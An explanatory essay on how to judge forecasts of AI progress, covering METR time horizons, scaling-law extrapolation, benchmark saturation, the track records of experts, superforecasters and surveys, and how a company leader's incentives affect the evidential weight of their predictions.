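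Performance on a single task is hard to predict, partly because scores can jump as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. The paper called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. If many abilities are like that, a smooth trend in loss is little help in predicting what the next model will do.

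Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring rules. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement per token therefore appears on the graph as a flat line followed by a sudden rise. When the three researchers gave partial credit instead, the jumps largely disappeared. More than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection occurred under two strict scoring rules.

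"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" correctly argues that many sudden jumps on performance graphs come from all-or-nothing scoring, but this helps forecasters less than one might hope. Someone adding up invoices needs every digit to be right, so the jump is real for them even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. To predict the jump, a forecaster must already have been tracking a smoother measure of the skill and know roughly what level the task requires.

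Meta used a method of this kind for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It first predicted how much probability the largest model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then converted that into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models. The forecast spanned a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and was only slightly too low. But Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Minor changes to an experiment, such as the text used to measure the loss, could alter the pattern completely. Hoffmann's formula also describes only the stage in which a model learns from text, while much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct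 answers.

### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expresses a model's performance in units of human work rather than loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, and set the success rate at 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then attempts each task about six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length in human time, t:

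log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects how capable the system is and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. For an invented system with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, and with t in minutes, the chance of success is 50% when 0.6 × log₂ t = 3.6, or at 64 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 24% chance of success on a four-hour task. The 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of about five, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

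A time horizon is expressed in the time people need for a task, not the time an AI system can work unattended, and the systems usually finish far faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task may take much less time for an employee who knows the code. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

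In March 2025 the longest measured horizon was about one hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To forecast a later horizon, one multiplies the starting horizon by 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time). For November 2026, twenty months later, this gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. But the latest models had been improving faster than the long-run average, and someone who judged that the doubling time was now four months would have forecast 2^(20/4), or 32 hours.

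Later estimates of the doubling time fall between those two. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several, depending on the starting year and the set of tasks. Nobody had these figures in March 2025, but applying them to the same starting point shows how much the forecasts can vary.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026, starting from 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as first published | 7 months | 7 hours |
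| Since 2019, larger task set | 196.5 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023, original task set | 165.3 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023, larger task set | 130.8 days | 25 hours |
| The faster trend of 2024–25 | 4 months | 32 hours |

In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, and the faster trend's was slightly too high. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured that figure on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, one hour in March 2025 would have grown to 47 hours by November 2026, so the rate describes recent progress and not the whole twenty months.

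All five rows follow METR's trend, so a claimant who says only that a forecast "follows the trend" hasn't explained the main choice, which is how far back the series should start. A short series picks up a real change sooner than a long one, but it depends on very few models, so flukes are less likely to average out. When *METR time horizons now 10x year* drew attention to the faster trend in early 2026, that trend was based on six data points.

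Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how hard the choice was at the time. He had thought there were fairly good arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but horizons fell short of that. He estimated that they had doubled every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but much less than he had thought possible.

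The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had the same problem five months later, and published both her forecast and her change of mind. In January 2026 the record was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her middle estimate to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6 was released, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them. She knew the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, but she also cited AI agents that had written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, all well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. In November METR reported 27 hours,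 which is much closer to her original forecast. She may still be right about what the systems can do, since she doubted that METR could build tests hard enough to keep up with them.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A claim that horizons are doubling every few months is therefore better supported than a claim that a given model can handle a 27-hour task.

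The link from scores to useful work is the weakest of the three. METR itself finds that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

### How a trend can mislead

People choose which series to show and tend to pick the ones that rise. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. A graph of that result over time would so far be a flat line at zero, which people would be unlikely to share widely. Developers also train towards whatever the popular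 graphs measure. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

Changing the set of test tasks can change a trend's slope even if the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8. The margins of error overlap, so the figures don't contradict each other, but switching from the first to the second would roughly double a forecast for twenty months later. METR had good reasons for the change, since it added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, but a reader who sees only the new curve might conclude that AI progress had suddenly sped up.

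METR needed longer tasks because the best models were failing fewer and fewer of its existing ones. This problem, called saturation, eventually affects most benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and that trend cannot continue past 100%. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but each task set limits how long a horizon it can measure. In February 2026, METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

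When models near the ceiling of a test, the analyst's decisions start to affect the results as much as the models' performance does. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and barely changed those of older models. An error like this distorts the most recent part of the trend, where forecasters look for signs of a speed-up.

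Equal steps on a scale of AI capability may not be equally difficult, even if the measurements are accurate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so the shape of a curve can't show whether progress is exponential or hitting a wall. The curves are still useful for forecasting, because a prediction that models will complete 40-hour tasks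 by a given date can be tested whether or not difficulty rises evenly with task length.

The way people draw and share a curve adds another distortion. On an ordinary axis, anything that doubles regularly looks flat for years and then shoots upwards, and the take-off always seems to be happening now. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the same data form a straight line. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople post screenshots of METR's graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, although the graph covers mainly software tasks. A reader can guard against this by asking for the data and redrawing the graph.

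### The argument that scaling would run out

A trend that depends on a growing input lasts only as long as that input keeps growing. At fourfold growth a year, computation increases a thousandfold in five years, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Such trends can persist partly because people plan around them, though planning can't create inputs that don't exist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as its official roadmap.

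In June 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths* that scaling would eventually run out. They said that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, not what it will be able to do, that developers were running short of good training text, and that customers wanted smaller, cheaper models. Sarma and colleagues cite a different objection from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who holds that models trained to predict text can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan.

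The subtitle gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong, and it must eventually be true of any physical input. The argument about next-word prediction was sound, as the mixed record on benchmark scores shows. Greenblatt's account of 2025 also partly supports the sceptics, because several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. But anyone who took the essay to mean that progress was about to stall was badly wrong. Developers found another input to scale in reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text.

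That source of growth may have its own limit. The post on tenfold yearly growth predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. A developer can multiply that spending many times over at little cost while it is a small share of the budget, but afterwards it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year, though the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

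There is some evidence of a further speed-up. METR examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), with no sign of strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's main graph with different trend lines and selections of models, and found that the points also fitted a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more modest rise in the slope to 1.63 times its earlier value.

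## Whether trend-based forecasts have beaten intuition

Forecasters who don't extend a trend mostly rely on intuition about how hard a task is and how soon somebody might manage it. When political scientists compared experts' judgement in their field with crude statistical extrapolation, the experts did worse. Grace and colleagues mentioned that result in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but hoped AI researchers would do better, because performance in areas such as game-playing and computer vision had risen regularly enough for experts to use the pattern in their forecasts.

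Most people who have scored AI forecasts since then did not record how each forecaster arrived at a number. Any comparison of methods therefore depends on the reasons some forecasters gave and on extrapolating trends for the same questions afterwards.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest with prizes for forecasts on four AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the score reached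 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt thought his own forecast for MATH would have been worse than theirs, since theirs had seemed aggressive to him.

Bad luck and poor software explain some of the miss. The 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts fell due, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that worked without that limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

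Extending a trend might not have helped. Hardly anyone had tested a model on MATH by then, and the benchmark's creators had looked at the one trend available, the rise in scores with model size. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they found accuracy "increasing very slowly" and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as bigger models. Their reasoning was sound, but the score jumped within eighteen months with Minerva, a model given extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at the history of other new benchmarks instead. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

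For the second year, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts and published his reasoning in July 2022. He looked at overall trends and also listed specific improvements that researchers were likely to make, which he thought could easily add 14 points to the MATH score. By June 2023 the MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his middle estimate, and the MMLU score had reached 86.4%, somewhat above his middle estimate for that test. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. In July 2022 the Hypermind forecasters' median forecast for MMLU a year later was only 72.5%, although he estimated that combining two existing models' methods would already have given 74.2%. He pointed out that his own good result covers only two questions.

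### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's surveys come closer to measuring plain intuition. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. After the release of ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called them "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Only one result, AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

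Planned Obsolescence rates the same survey less favourably. The researchers predicted progress that was too slow in language and programming and too fast in games and robotics, so the average looks right partly because opposite errors cancelled. Alexander's table gives another reason for doubt. Of the 32 median forecasts, 15 were exactly ten years away, which looks more like a round number than a separate judgement about each task. All six milestones that came early were among those 15.

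In the summer of 2022 Grace put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey was run, including a poker program's victory over a World Series champion in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT met five others three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for them had been four to ten years. The correlation between how soon the researchers expected AI to do a task and whether it had done so was only 0.1 to 0.2, so their sense of which tasks were hard for AI was almost no help in predicting what it would do next.

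Alexander suspects that people asked such questions tend to name a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if people had named the same length of time in both. Answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061. When she asked when they could do so for every occupation, it was 2138.

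### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters were an obvious group to try instead. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015 as evidence that tracking accuracy can pick out people who forecast much better than a baseline. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers.

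The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes AI results on a third benchmark, QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
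| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong, but they also gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

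Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

That is the best evidence for extrapolation in any of these records, but it says little about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for questions about nuclear weapons but badly for scores on the MATH benchmark.

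On at least one AI question, the participants would have done better to follow the trend. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100–180 million. The computation used for leading models was then growing severalfold a year, and the State of AI Report says a billion-dollar run has already happened. The experts' initial estimates were much higher, but they lowered them after discussion, which made this forecast worse.

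### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, provides cleaner evidence on benchmark forecasts made one year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes 421 respondents who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI wrote up the results. Most respondents had a little experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

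OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the table gives the best scores after that announcement. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
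| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Predicting no change, which did so well in the tournament, would have been less accurate on all five benchmarks.

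A few dozen people explained their answers, which gives some direct evidence about method. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the Cybench forecasts missed partly because people remarked on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing scores, and partly because of a belief that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On RE-Bench, people whose forecasts fell between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the result, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast higher or lower. But people who extrapolated still reached different answers.

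Some respondents made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench, forecasting close to 90% when the best model got 80.9%. They argued from a familiar pattern in which scores climb steeply once they start to rise, then level off near the maximum. The reviewer found their arguments sensible even in hindsight and wasn't sure why the scores had stopped short.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The LEAP panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In the round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That put AI five years ahead of the forecast, but a reader pointed out that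 the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own for LEAP. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Most of the LEAP panel expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked reasonable in October. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best model passed that a year early.

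Todd forecast by extending trends, so his errors show how that method can go wrong. In early 2025 he knew that progress had been faster since 2024, but not whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark, where a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

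Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 offer a comparison with trend-based ones, because most of hers had no data series to extrapolate. She named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five that year and about a 20% chance for each of the others. In August, she reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching them 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead and video games a bit ahead, while logistics was roughly on schedule. She had seen no evidence of an AI system organising a wedding for a hundred guests from start to finish, and it wasn't clear that one could manage a child's birthday party.

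### Forecasts about mathematics

Almost everyone who forecast AI's progress in mathematics expected it to be slower than it was. The forecasters included Grace's respondents, the tournament's participants, Todd, Cotra, LEAP's experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and the few people who have answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

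| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI proves theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | Median 2066 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | Median 2037 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% |
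| Cotra | January 2026 | AI writes a paper fit for a top journal by the end of 2026 | About 20% |
| Metaculus (17 people) | October 2024 onwards | AI solves a Millennium problem alone, with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 |

By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Planned Obsolescence judges that AI progress had exceeded Cotra's forecast about a journal paper in spirit, though some readers doubted that an AI system could write up its results well enough. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024, less than two years earlier, was therefore about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric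 Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Extrapolation would have helped little here. AI had solved no Millennium problems before 2026, so extending that trend would have predicted zero. A forecaster could have extended benchmark scores instead, but would then have had to judge how problems with known answers relate to research. Todd expected a wide gap between the two, which was a reasonable intuition about mathematics but made his forecast badly wrong.

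### A trend that was too slow

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in AI Digest's survey, did have earlier scores to extrapolate from. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, a gain of 16.7 points. At the same rate, it would rise another 12.5 points in nine months, reaching 53% in September 2026.

A straight line suits this kind of score badly, since it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid the problem by extending the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction:

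- At 24% the log-odds are −1.15, and at 40.7% they are −0.38, so they rose by 0.78 in the year.
- Nine months at that rate adds 0.58, which brings them to 0.21.
- Log-odds of 0.21 correspond to a score of 55%.

Todd reports that the actual score by September was 94%, so both methods seem to have missed by about 40 points. But in the meantime, the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a second version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so corrections can raise scores even if the models haven't improved. GPT-5.2 scored just over 40% on the original version, according to AIGazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Hits 40% Score, Dominates FrontierMath Rankings*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports a score of 67% for the same model on the corrected version.

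The starting figure isn't comparable either. It came from OpenAI's own test of o3 on an early set of 180 problems (systems-analysis.ru, *FrontierMath*), while the later private set has 290 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*).

Starting from 67% in December 2025 and adding the same 0.58 gives 78% in September 2026. That forecast is still too low, but by 16 points instead of 39. Scores on the original version also suggest a smaller miss. The results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* imply a score of about 50% for that model, which Epoch tested before the June update. The two lines above don't reach 50% until late June or July, so progress was faster than the trend, but perhaps not dramatically.

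A shorter trend would have done much better. On the corrected problems, an OpenAI model from October 2025 scored 56%, so the record rose by 11 points in about two months. Extending that rise in log-odds gives about 93% for September, which is almost exactly right, while a straight line gives an impossible 113%. Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, because the corrected problems didn't exist yet. Two models are also hardly enough to establish a trend, and it is easy to make extrapolation look good by choosing the window afterwards.

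The corrections also make AI Digest's best result less impressive. Its respondents predicted 40% on a test whose faulty problems lowered scores. With sound problems, the starting score would also have been higher, but there is no reason to think the median forecast would have matched the result so closely.

### What the evidence supports

Most of these records come from a few years in which AI progress sped up, which favored anyone who expected more progress, whatever their method. The tournament offers a partial check because it also covered green technology. The experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The AI experts' better results may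 therefore be partly due to ordinary enthusiasm for their own field.

These results are also less independent than they seem. In the tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four resulted from better language models, so the true ratio is probably much closer to that for a single question. The tournament and Steinhardt's contest also both include MATH and MMLU, and AI Digest's survey and Todd's scoring both include FrontierMath.

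The choice of questions also favours forecasts of fast progress. People build benchmarks for abilities they expect to improve, and drop them once the scores stop changing. Cotra acknowledges she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Grace's 2016 list was more varied, and the researchers surveyed overestimated progress on its games and robotics questions.

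Some forecasters use both extrapolation and intuition, as Steinhardt did, and a crowd's median blends the methods of everyone in it. Crowds on Metaculus have done reasonably well on AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that their average Brier score in a 2018–19 tournament on the site was 0.146 on the questions settled by then, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Alexander cites a later analysis of 56 AI questions in which Metaculus clearly beat a formula that predicts an event only from how often it has happened before, though by less than on other subjects. So judgement can beat a crude formula, at least when many people pool it and the site gives more weight to those with good records.

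When a benchmark has a usable series and the deadline is about a year away, these records modestly favour starting from the recent trend rather than from an impression of how hard the tasks are. Researchers' impressions did very badly in 2022 and again on mathematics. The evidence that extrapolation beats careful judgement on AI is much weaker, because people who looked at trends and then adjusted for specific developments have done about as well as anyone. Since 2024 the usual fault of trend-based forecasts has been relying too much on the older, slower part of the series, but a forecaster who always predicted faster progress to correct for this would have been wrong about SWE-bench.

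Nobody has yet measured a likelihood ratio for trend-based forecasts, but it may become possible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* analyses 1.7 million words in which panellists explained their forecasts. As more of the questions resolve, somebody could use those explanations to sort the forecasts by method, then score them.

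## What the claimant stands to gain or lose

Listeners can usually see what a claimant hopes to gain from a forecast, even though they often can't tell how the claimant arrived at it. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. According to Fortune (2025), many researchers regarded such remarks as marketing, and the predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

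The case for discounting AI companies' bold forecasts is that they bring in money, recruits and attention straight away, while any harm to the company from being wrong comes later or not at all. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that venture capital strengthens this incentive because it funds companies with no profits in return for a chance of enormous growth. Vague promises suit this kind of funding because investors with different hopes can all back AGI, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. A company developing a specific product such as insulin has much less room to redefine its goal.

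### How an interest affects the value of a claim

This argument shows that executives might make bold forecasts whether or not the evidence supported them, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false. Suppose a listener gives some advance in AI a 30% chance of arriving within a year, and an executive then announces that it will. The announcement's likelihood ratio determines how much the listener should change that estimate. The percentages below are invented.

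| Executive | Would announce it if true | Would announce it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always promotes the product | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| Knows the product and sometimes holds back | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Knows the product and risks a fraud charge | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |

If an executive always promotes the product, a listener who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true before hearing the executive should stay at 30%. Dropping to 10% would be a mistake, because an interest can make a claim worthless as evidence but is not evidence against it. To judge a real executive's claim, a listener needs to know which way the incentive pushes, what the executive knows, and what they would lose by making a false statement.

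It is often unclear which claims a company's incentives favor. Executives at five companies that sell or promote AI have disagreed publicly about its dangers. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could lead to human extinction, which some critics read as a boast about the product's power. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical", and Amazon's Jeff Bezos was also dismissive. OpenAI's Sam Altman recently admitted that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*. Predicting layoffs could help him sell software to employers, and playing them down could help him with politicians. Since self-interest could explain either statement, it doesn't help much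 in deciding which one to believe.

Claims are also hard to judge by the claimant's interests because the people with the most to gain often know the most about unreleased systems. When AI Digest ran its survey at the end of 2024, respondents had to guess how good the next models would be, while staff at OpenAI were about to announce o3. Anthropic later withheld its Mythos model from the public, so for a time its employees knew of abilities that outsiders couldn't test. This advantage covers perhaps the next model or two, so a chief executive's forecast for 2030 depends on much the same public trends as everyone else's.

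### Company leaders' record

The best test of the marker so far is Todd's scoring, which found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Superforecasters, who had no product to sell, missed by more because they were too pessimistic. For instance, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

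A listener who ignored the executives and trusted the superforecasters would therefore have been further from the truth. This is good evidence against dismissing interested parties altogether. It is much weaker evidence that executives are the better forecasters, because superforecasters gave numbers for defined quantities on fixed dates, while executives mostly made remarks in interviews and essays that someone later had to interpret. For example, Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits the six-to-eighteen rule only if he meant code at Anthropic rather than everyone's code.

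The result also depends on which remarks a scorer remembers. Gizmodo quotes Amodei forecasting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman saying AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term. Neither deadline has passed. Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which on most readings didn't happen. There are so few leaders that including or omitting one could change the verdict on the whole group. They also watch the same results and compete for the same staff, so if five of them forecast correctly, those successes are far from independent.

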